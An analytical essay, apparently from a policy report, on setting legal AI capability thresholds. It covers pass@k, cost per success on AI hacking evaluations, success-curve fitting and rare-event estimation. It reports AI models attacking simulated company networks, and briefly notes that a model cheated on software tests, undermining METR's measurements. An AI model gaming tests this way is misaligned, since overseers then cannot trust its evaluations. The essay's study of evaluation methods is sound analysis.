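Solving the formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the number of independent attempts that a system with success rate p needs to reach a chosen confidence q:

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

A system with a low success rate p needs roughly k = 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that succeeds 3% of the time needs 99 attempts, and possibly more if the attempts are not fully independent.

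A tester never knows p, only that c of n runs succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that has since become standard:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. With one success in ten runs, pass@5 is 50%, because half of all sets of five runs include the successful one. The shortcut would have given 41%. The estimator does not work for more attempts than the tester made, so a law that set a budget of 1,000 attempts would require at least 1,000 runs or an assumption of independence.

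Many evaluations allow few attempts. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes on hacking tasks. Each model had one attempt per task and, on the harder tasks, at most 25 actions. A six-minute horizon measured that way is very weak evidence of what a patient attacker could have done with the same models.

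### Expected cost per success

The case for counting money rather than attempts comes from Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*. Irregular, which tests AI models for dangerous hacking abilities, reports how a leading model did on two of the company's own challenges. One involves a misused cryptographic scheme. The other requires the model to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

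| | Misused cryptography | Moving through a network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost per run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success | 175 | 71 |
| Cost of those runs | $667 | $2,853 |

The last two rows are not Irregular's, but follow from the formula for k. They matter because expected cost per success is an average, and an attacker who spends exactly $224 on the first challenge still has about a 36% chance of ending up with nothing. If E is the expected cost per success and B the attacker's budget, then for low success rates:

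chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−B/E)

A budget of three times E therefore gives about a 95% chance of at least one success, whatever the success rate and the price of a run.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges like these as "practically solved" because the main remaining obstacle is the cost of trying again. The argument applies to attackers who can aim at many targets and lose little when they fail. Irregular accepts that when a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the chance of succeeding within a few tries can matter more than cost.

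Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits from a measure that requires more thorough testing. This commercial interest does not affect the arithmetic, but the challenges are private, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures. A success rate as low as 1.7% may also be based on very few successes. If it came from one success in 60 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would be about $43 to $9,000.

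Developers seldom publish the numbers needed to measure success within a budget. Irregular names two exceptions among system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of a trial and of a successful trial on one hacking benchmark, and an update to the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

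For a challenge that a model never solves, Irregular wants evaluators to say how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 means much more than failure after $2. The previous section's calculation for unbroken failures makes this exact. After n failed runs, the highest plausible success rate is about 3/n. If the runs cost S in total, each cost S/n, so the lowest plausible cost per success is:

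(S/n) ÷ (3/n) = S/3

Failure after spending $10,000 thus suggests that each success costs at least about $3,300, and failure after spending $2 suggests at least about 67 cents. A legislature can choose the required number of runs on this basis. To show that a system costs more than a legal limit of $1,000 per success, a tester has to spend about $3,000 on runs that all fail.

### How long each attempt should be

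A tester also has to decide when to give up on a run. Most evaluations cap the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that developers charge for) per run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular studied the effect of this cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that as the cap rises, the expected cost per success first falls and then rises. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

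A setting with a low success rate can cost less per success than one with a higher rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, the short runs would need 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million, so an attacker who cared only about cost would choose the short runs. Shorter runs may also be cheaper per success on Irregular's network challenge, where successful runs cost $7.15 on average and all runs together averaged $40.18, because failed runs tended to continue until they hit the limit. If every success came within the first $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success instead of $965.

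Short runs cannot replace long ones on every task. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's experiment were solved only after the cap rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A budget rule should therefore fix the total sum and let the tester divide it between runs however works best. If the rule fixed both the number and length of runs, the tester could miss the attacker's cheapest option.

### A simulated network attack

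A cutoff and a budget rule can classify the same model differently, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

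Under a law that required success half the time on this task, Mythos Preview would not have counted as capable in April but would have in May. It would have counted in both months under a law that allowed ten attempts, since a 30% success rate gives a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. AISI concluded in April, without a majority of successes, that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access.

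The change between April and May may partly be luck. Two checkpoints that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in ten runs about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7% to 65%, so ten runs are too few to tell whether the model was above or below a 50% cutoff. The budget rule is less sensitive to this uncertainty. Even at a 7% success rate, 42 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A full-length run by the older Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 42 attempts at that price would cost about $3,600. Mythos Preview may have cost more, but many criminal groups could still afford 42 attempts at ten times the price.

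Other models have since finished the same attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts in results reported by The Decoder, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's May report. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 1 of 10 when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) took the single success to indicate that the model could attack weakly defended networks autonomously. With a 10% success rate per attempt, an attacker would need 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

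Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights, which let anyone download and run the model. This matters under a budget rule because the company can't cut off someone running a copy on a private machine, so the attacker's money is the only limit on the number of attempts. A company that serves a model from its own computers can notice a customer who fails at the same intrusion 28 times and close the account.

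By the end of the year, stronger models had removed the disagreement for tasks of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 78%, which is enough to meet a 50% cutoff but just short of establishing 80%.

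The two rules again give different results on harder tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten long hacking scenarios, nine of which the model solved at least once. On a separate set of challenges against real software and devices, it succeeded on 39% of those rated hard and none in the top category. As models improve, their occasional successes come on harder and perhaps more dangerous tasks, so a legislature cannot assume that the choice between the two rules will stop mattering.

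### Who sets the budget

A legislature cannot determine by measurement whether to assume ten attempts or 10,000, or a budget of $1,000 or $1 million. Critics can fairly object that a budget rule makes a political choice look technical.

Choosing a budget is hard to avoid, though, because a 50% or 80% cutoff also depends on one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the 80% horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. A statute with an 8-hour limit at 80% would cover those models only under the higher cap. If the statute did not specify a cap, whoever ran the test would decide whether they were covered.

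Setting the budget in money at least gives legislators a question they can debate. They may well have a view on whether anybody with $1,000 should be able to buy a break-in at a hospital, while few will have a considered view on whether a fitted success rate should be 50% or 80%. Irregular suggests tying the figure to the attackers' resources, and thinks the less skilled groups it worries about could afford operations costing $100 or even $1,000. The legislature would still have to decide which attackers to base the figure on, and justify that choice in public.

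Counting attempts instead of money would weaken the rule, because attempts differ widely in price. On Irregular's challenges in the joint study with AISI, average costs ranged from under $1 to nearly $100 per run. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers within a single run, which raised average scores on five benchmarks by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with the first answer alone. A developer facing a limit on pass@10 could argue that each submission was a separate attempt, even if a regulator counted the whole run as one.

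### Falling prices

If a legal threshold is set in money, an unchanged model can cross it when computing becomes cheaper. Irregular mentions that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year. At that rate, which is an illustration, not a forecast, a model's expected cost per success would fall from $5,000 to a $1,000 limit in about eight months.

Current prices already vary enough to change a model's legal status. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack run costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. These figures compare different models and don't show the price of any one model falling. V4-Pro also got less far in the simulated network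 attack, so its lower price per run may not mean a lower cost per success.

They do give a sense of scale for the system in the licensing example, which finishes 3% of its week-long projects. AISI estimates that agents need billions of tokens for week-long work. One billion tokens would cost about $850 at the average price of the Opus runs, so each finished project would cost about $28,000, and a buyer would do better to hire an engineer. At DeepSeek's price, a model with the same success rate would need only about $400. (Someone would also have to find the three good projects among 100. If checking each one cost $100, that would add about $3,300 per success, and the price of tokens would hardly matter any more.)

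Irregular answers the objection by arguing that cheaper attacks really are more dangerous. If an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, many more people can carry it out, and it makes no difference to the victims whether the model improved or the price fell. I see no good reply to this point about danger, but it does not settle what is fair to a developer who obeyed the law when it released the model. A developer can at least withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once the public has downloaded it.

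A statute could set its limit in tokens, so that falling prices would not change it, but the limit would then not reflect the greater danger that lower prices bring. Tokens from different models also require different amounts of computing. It would be better to test at release against the prices that the regulator expects over the model's working life. If prices fell tenfold a year and people used the model for two years, a limit of $1,000 at the end of that period would mean a limit of $100,000 on the day of release. The tester would have to spend about $300,000 on failed runs for each task, by the rule of three, to show that the model was above the release-day limit. The forecast could be badly wrong, but developers would know their obligations before release.

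The regulator should also base the budget on the cost of computing, not the developer's prices. Otherwise a developer could escape the law by charging more, and a price war could trigger an investigation over a harmless discount.

### Rich and poor attackers

A single limit on the cost per success cannot account for both well-funded actors and everyone else. A limit of $1,000 would leave out a model whose successes cost $50,000 each, although a government or a large criminal group could easily pay that. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that evaluation results at high budgets indicate what well-funded actors could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate how accessible misuse is to everyone else.

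The best argument for a low limit is that rich attackers gain less from AI. States can already employ skilled hackers to break into chosen targets, and Irregular sees the main danger in many simultaneous complex attacks by people who could not previously have managed them. This argument is persuasive for ordinary cybercrime, but much less so for harms that even states cannot yet cause, or harms so severe that a single rich attacker would be enough. In those cases, the law may need to prevent even an expensive success.

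An attacker's cost per success may also differ from the evaluator's. An experienced group may have better tools and spend less, while a beginner who cannot reproduce the evaluator's software will spend more. Irregular recommends a safety margin to allow for these differences. A generous margin protects against the experts but also covers models that most people could not use to do harm.

A limit set in money would also affect legitimate users. If two models succeed equally often at a dangerous task, the limit covers the cheaper one first, and cheap models are the ones students and small firms can afford. A legislature could soften this effect by varying the duties with the cost per success. It might require a licence for models below $1,000, and only secure storage and a notice to the regulator for those between $1,000 and $1 million. Showing that a model was exempt from both sets of duties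 would take about $3 million of failed runs for each task, which probably only a large developer could afford.

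## The case for judging the low end of the whole success curve

A budget rule tests one task at a time, and clearing a model on a single task can cost millions of dollars in failed runs. Supporters of the fourth option would instead estimate how quickly a system's success rate falls across the full range of task lengths. They would set the threshold at the low end of the success curve, such as the 10% or 1% horizon, because someone who can discard failures can exploit a low success rate.

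Imagine two systems, A and B, that each finish half of all 10-hour tasks. A's 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, and B's is 3.5 times its own. Those ratios are close to the extremes among the models METR has measured. On METR's logistic curve, the two systems compare as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours 51 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours |
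| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 30% | 18% |
| Success rate on 400-hour tasks | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Independent attempts for a 95% chance of finishing a 400-hour task | 30 | 180 |
| 1% horizon | 20,600 hours | 640 hours |

A 50% cutoff treats A and B alike. A 2-hour limit on the 80% horizon would regulate B but not A, although A is about six times as likely to finish a ten-week project. Someone worried about misuse would want the reverse, which a 1,000-hour limit on the 1% horizon would achieve.

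### Four shapes for the curve

Nobody has tested an AI system on hundreds of 1,000-hour tasks, so a 1% horizon has to be estimated by fitting a curve to results on shorter tasks. The possible curves rest on different assumptions about why AI systems fail at long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest. Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon h is the system's half-life:

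success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

p-horizon = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If a long task were a chain of subtasks and an agent could not recover from failing any of them, an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work would have a one in four chance of finishing two days' work. Ord thought this exponential curve fit METR's 2025 data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter instead of two. It puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, and the measured figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%. The curve did not fit the results for human contractors, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where it predicts a much lower rate.

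Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6. They persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate, and in February 2026 his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* recommended the Weibull instead for estimating 10% or 99% horizons. If k is 0.6, an agent ten times as far into a task fails at about 40% of the earlier rate. Perhaps agents that survive the early stages have understood the task, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks of the same length would produce the same pattern.

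On METR's logistic curve, the failure rate also falls as tasks get longer. For very long tasks it falls almost in inverse proportion to length, faster than on the Weibull curve, so a small chance of success remains at longer task lengths.

The fourth candidate is the Cauchy curve:

success rate = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(b × ln(h/t))

METR tried a Cauchy curve because models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve allows for almost no such failures. The Cauchy curve's thick tails allow for many more. But because the curve is symmetrical, it also predicts many more successes on extremely long tasks. For those tasks, the ratio of task length to the 50% horizon has to be roughly squared for the predicted success rate to fall from 2% to 1%.

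The shape of the curve matters when estimating success on longer tasks. If a system like Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 10% of the time at a given task length, doubling that length lowers its success rate to 1% under a constant failure rate, about 4% under the Weibull, and 6% or 7% under the logistic.

### The 1% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions contains enough figures to calculate a 1% horizon for Opus 4.6 on several curves. METR fitted each curve to the model's results, then estimated how the horizons would change if the human completion times contained no noise. It published the adjusted horizons and the percentage changes, so we can recover the original horizons by division. On the Weibull curve, the adjustment cut the 50% horizon by 39% to 6 hours 49 minutes (409 minutes), so the original was 409 / 0.61 = 670 minutes, or 11 hours 10 minutes. The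 adjustment raised the 80% horizon by 9% to 74 minutes, so the original was 74 / 1.09 = 68 minutes.

Two points are enough to fix a two-parameter curve. For the Weibull:

k = ln(ln 0.5 / ln 0.8) / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon) = 1.133 / 2.290 = 0.495

1% horizon = 50% horizon × (ln 0.01 / ln 0.5)^(1/k) = 11.2 hours × 45.9 ≈ 510 hours

For the logistic:

b = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

1% horizon = 50% horizon × 99^(1/b)

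METR's standard logistic, which gives each model its own slope, puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. This implies a slope, b, of 0.595 and a 1% horizon of about 27,000 hours, or about 2,250 times the 50% horizon. METR also fitted a logistic with one slope for all models, in which the 50% and 80% horizons work out at 8 hours 21 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes. In that fit, b is 0.84 and the 1% horizon is about 2,000 hours, or 241 times the 50% horizon. METR did not fit a curve with a constant failure rate, but one drawn through the standard 50% horizon gives a 1% horizon of 12 hours × 6.64, or 80 hours.

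| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 10% horizon | 1% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 10% | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 27% | 130 hours | 510 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 21% | 115 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Logistic, own slope | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 33% | 480 hours | 27,000 hours |

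(METR did not publish the last three columns. They follow from the formulas above, and rounding in METR's percentages could move them by up to about a tenth.)

Measured in full-time work, the four 1% horizons are two weeks, three months, a year and more than 13 years. METR found that reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The 1% horizons from the three METR fits in the table differ by a factor of more than 50, or about 340 if the constant rate is included.

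The constant-rate curve deserves the least weight here because its 80% horizon is more than twice as long as in any of the three METR fits. If the curve passed through the 80% horizon instead, its 1% horizon would be only 24 hours. The Cauchy curve is at the other extreme, though METR shows its results only in charts. Even if a model's 50% horizon were just twice its 80% horizon, the Cauchy curve would put its 1% horizon at about nine million times its 50% horizon, which is not credible.

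A law that set its threshold at a 1% success rate on 1,000-hour tasks would cover Opus 4.6 under either logistic curve but exempt it under the Weibull. The legislature would have to specify the curve in the statute, and a developer's lawyer could reasonably challenge that choice.

### Why the data do not settle it

METR's comparison gives little reason to choose one curve over another. The shared-slope logistic predicted omitted tasks best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic fits did similarly well. Ord says the logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. He accepts that nobody knows which is right. The two curves also differ at very high success rates, where the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's.

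The curves diverge only at task lengths for which METR has no data. As of March 2026, no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, and every 10% horizon in the table exceeds that. When METR enlarged the suite in January, 31 of its 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026). Only five are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Cotra points out that the human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses than measurements. METR concedes that the "right hand tail of the curve is not meaningfully constrained".

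Failures at trivial tasks flatten METR's logistic curve, which raises predicted success on very long tasks. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks and refitted the curve, the horizons were 9 hours at 50% and just over 2 hours at 80%. These imply a 1% horizon of at most about 1,300 hours, compared with 27,000 hours when the failures were included. Removing failures on tasks that take a few minutes thus cut the estimate for projects lasting years at least twentyfold. This sensitivity to short tasks creates a loophole in a 50% limit, and the loophole would be far wider in a 1% limit.

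Small errors in the slope have similarly large effects. If the slope for Opus 4.6 were 10% steeper and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the 1% horizon would halve. METR's rough correction for noise in the human times reduces the 1% horizon from 27,000 hours to about 2,900 on the standard logistic, and from 510 to about 120 on the Weibull. METR warns against relying too heavily on the corrected figures, but a regulator could not ignore a possible error of that size.

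A more flexible curve would stop easy tasks from distorting the hard end. In his note for METR, the time-horizon author recommends a spline, a curve built from joined pieces whose only constraint is that success never rises with task length. But METR does not have enough tasks to fit the extra parameters. A regulator could also learn almost nothing from a spline about tasks longer than the longest one tested.

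### Whether systems differ in shape

Systems A and B are hypothetical, and the case for a tail rule depends on whether the success curves of real systems also differ in slope. If every system had the same slope, a system's 50% horizon would determine its 1% horizon. Both horizons would then rank systems identically, and the legislature might as well set its limit on the one that METR can measure.

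For past models, the evidence mostly points to a common shape. METR's shared slope has worked well, and Hamilton's k hardly changed as models improved, while λ accounted for the progress. The web version of Ord's paper explains that lowering the failure rate by the same factor throughout a task stretches every horizon by that factor, and that nothing else does. The 50% and 80% horizons have also doubled at almost the same speed, so the curve seems to have stretched without changing shape. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be an exception, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. But Hamilton's estimate of k for it was ordinary, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be noise.

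Human performance is the best evidence that success curves can differ in shape. Hamilton estimated a k of about 0.37 for METR's contractors. Under the Weibull model, the 1% horizon is about 23 times the 50% horizon when k is 0.6, and 167 times when k is 0.37. An AI system that learned to recover from its mistakes as well as those contractors could therefore have a 1% horizon seven times as long as that of today's models with the same 50% horizon, and a 50% cutoff would miss the change.

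Recent figures from outside METR's suite can support either view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. In March, the odds of failure doubled from the shorter band to the longer one, but in October they rose only 1.6-fold. If the middles of the two bands are one doubling apart, the logistic slope fell from 1.0 to about 0.66, so the agents improved disproportionately on long tasks. On a Weibull, k barely moved, from 0.47 to 0.44, and the whole curve simply stretched. (Two bands are very little to go on, and the mix of work may have changed in the meantime.)

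The logistic slopes can at least be compared with METR's older *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which used an average slope at which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For Opus 4.6, the factor is 1.5. The post excluded benchmarks where this factor was below 1.28 for most models, because task length then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much. If the slope kept flattening, the 1% horizon would become longer but less meaningful.

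### Longer tasks and more attempts

Supporters can reply that these are problems with today's test suite and that governments could pay for a better one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for longer tasks because the strongest models had nearly saturated the existing suite, and the November round by Kinniment and colleagues included some longer tasks.

Testing on longer tasks would show which curve is right over the range they cover. A few dozen tasks of 100 to 200 hours might be enough to rule out a constant failure rate. That curve predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds about once in 300 attempts at 100 hours, while the others predict success rates between 11% and 22%. Measuring a 1% horizon directly is much harder. The METR author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks per band of length, and a 1% horizon would need about as many, because a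 1% success rate is as hard to measure as a 1% failure rate. If each task took a person 500 hours, timing one person per task would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 working years.

The tasks would also have to be almost impossible to cheat on. If models could pass 2% of tasks at every length by cheating, the measured success rate would never fall below 2%, and every model's measured 1% horizon would be infinite. Cheating already kept METR from getting a robust 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it distorts a 1% horizon far more.

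Beyond some length, it also becomes unclear what counts as a task, and nobody has defined the work that a 1% horizon of 27,000 hours would cover. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. The METR author asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. He says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the system works with a person.

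A regulator could avoid part of the problem by fixing the task length and measuring the success rate. At 40 hours, the four curves for Opus 4.6 give success rates between 10% and 33%, which differ by a factor of about three instead of 340. The regulator could also run trials at that length instead of relying on the curves. Success generally falls with length, so a low rate on 40-hour tasks would also limit the rate on longer tasks of the same kind. This measurement would show that A is more likely than B to finish a 40-hour project, but it would not distinguish them on 400-hour projects.

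Repeated attempts at one task mainly help to measure the success rate on that task. At the roughly $850 per run estimated earlier for week-long work, 300 runs of one project would cost about $255,000, and if all of them failed, the regulator could be fairly confident that the success rate on that project was below about 1%. That is useful if the project is itself dangerous, but it is weak evidence about other projects of the same length, because a system may always solve one and never solve another. Trying 300 different tasks once each would give a much better estimate of the curve than repeating one task 300 times.

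Current evaluations before release fall far short of either number. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. A law could require more testing, but every release would then have to wait for the runs to finish.

### Forecasting rare events from many samples

Statistical methods can estimate some events that are too rare to observe directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to predict what a model would do across many thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. For each query they measured the probability of a harmful response, either from many samples or directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then looked at how the highest probability found among n queries grows with n. In the extreme tail, it roughly follows a straight line:

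−log(−log p_max) = c + d × log n

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest-risk queries and extended it. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse cases. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

This method could give a regulator a rough forecast of whether any of 100,000 differently worded requests will get a dangerous result, which a 300-run test cannot provide. But it extrapolates over the number of queries, so it wouldn't help a regulator get from 30-hour tasks to 500-hour ones. It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The cost would be prohibitive for long tasks. Jones and colleagues could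 often get a probability from the model in a single step, whereas 100 runs of each of 1,000 versions of a week-long project would cost about $85 million at $850 a run.

Later methods need fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the rule of three, direct testing would take about 30,000 samples without a harmful answer to rule out a rate that high.

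The method works well for harmful answers because the model can already produce them and its safety training mostly stops it from doing so. But a model that fails at 99% of week-long projects usually fails for lack of skill. Applying the method to such projects would require a closely related version that succeeds far more often, and a developer who had one would have a more capable system to license. The weights would also become unstable over a long run of millions of words, because each weight is the product of one ratio per word or word fragment. An outside tester would need access to the model's internal workings, too.

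*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more promising approach for long tasks. The method samples only from the original model, but regularly pauses to shift effort towards the partial outputs that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. The experiments concern safety-related text, but in principle a tester could do the same with a week-long project by saving the state of the most advanced runs and starting several new ones from each. If the project had five stages and 40% of runs that reached each stage got through it, overall success would be about 1% (0.4^5), and a tester could estimate each stage's success rate from a few dozen runs. Good partial work would be hard to recognise, since a mistake on the first day may show up only on the fifth. The tester would also still need a real task of the length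 in question, so the method would make rare successes easier to measure but would not extend the curve to longer tasks.

No estimate of this kind will be exact, so a regulator would need to know how far to trust each method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that estimation methods should be scored with different penalties for underestimates, which can miss real dangers, and overestimates, which cause false alarms. Such a score could help a regulator choose between tests. Someone would first have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, and that depends on how much harm a missed danger would do.

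## Does repetition turn rare success into dependable success?

Suppose a system succeeds in 2% of its attempts at week-long projects. If it has a 2% chance on every project, 100 independent attempts at any one of them give an 87% chance of at least one success. But if it always finishes 2% of the projects and never finishes the others, 100 attempts at each still finish only that 2%. A developer who reports a 2% success rate could have either kind of system.

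The formula for pass@k assumes a single success rate. If the rate differs between tasks, the share of tasks solved at least once, which researchers call coverage, is an average over the tasks, where pᵢ is the success rate on task i:

coverage after k attempts = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Extra attempts at a task the system nearly always solves are mostly wasted, so success rates that vary across tasks give lower coverage than equal rates with the same average. Putting the average rate into the pass@k formula therefore gives an upper bound on coverage, provided the attempts are independent. In the licensing example, 99 attempts give the system a 95% chance of success only if its success rate on that particular project is 3%. If 3% is an average over many projects, 99 attempts may barely improve the chance of success on most of them.

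### Variation between tasks

In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its average success rate is 50%. Ten attempts at each task would solve nearly all the mixed ones but none of those it never solves, so the share of tasks solved at least once would be about 67%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, ten attempts would raise that share to 99.9%.

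*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that differences in measured success between tasks are partly real and partly noise from small numbers of runs. Noise can't explain much of the GPT-5 result. METR currently runs each task six times. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task would then get six successes or six failures on only about 3% of tasks, compared with two-thirds in the GPT-5 result. It is less certain that tasks in the "never" group are beyond the system's ability, because a system with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six runs 53% of the time.

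*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports larger experiments on repeated attempts, using older models. Small models attempted mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each, and a coding model made 250 attempts at each fault in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems from the website GitHub. A few of the results appear below, next to the coverage that would have resulted if every problem had the same success rate.

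| Model and benchmark | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Coverage | Coverage if all rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | about 86% |

Repetition helped. With 250 attempts at each fault, the coding model fixed 56% of them, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt. But it did not fix the other 44%, and none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

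Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why coverage grows so slowly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over many problems, the results often follow a power law instead, which improves much more slowly:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens only if many problems have tiny success rates and the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. A few attempts are enough to solve the easier problems, so further progress depends on the nearly impossible ones. Once coverage is high, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if b is 0.5 and 16 times if b is 0.25.

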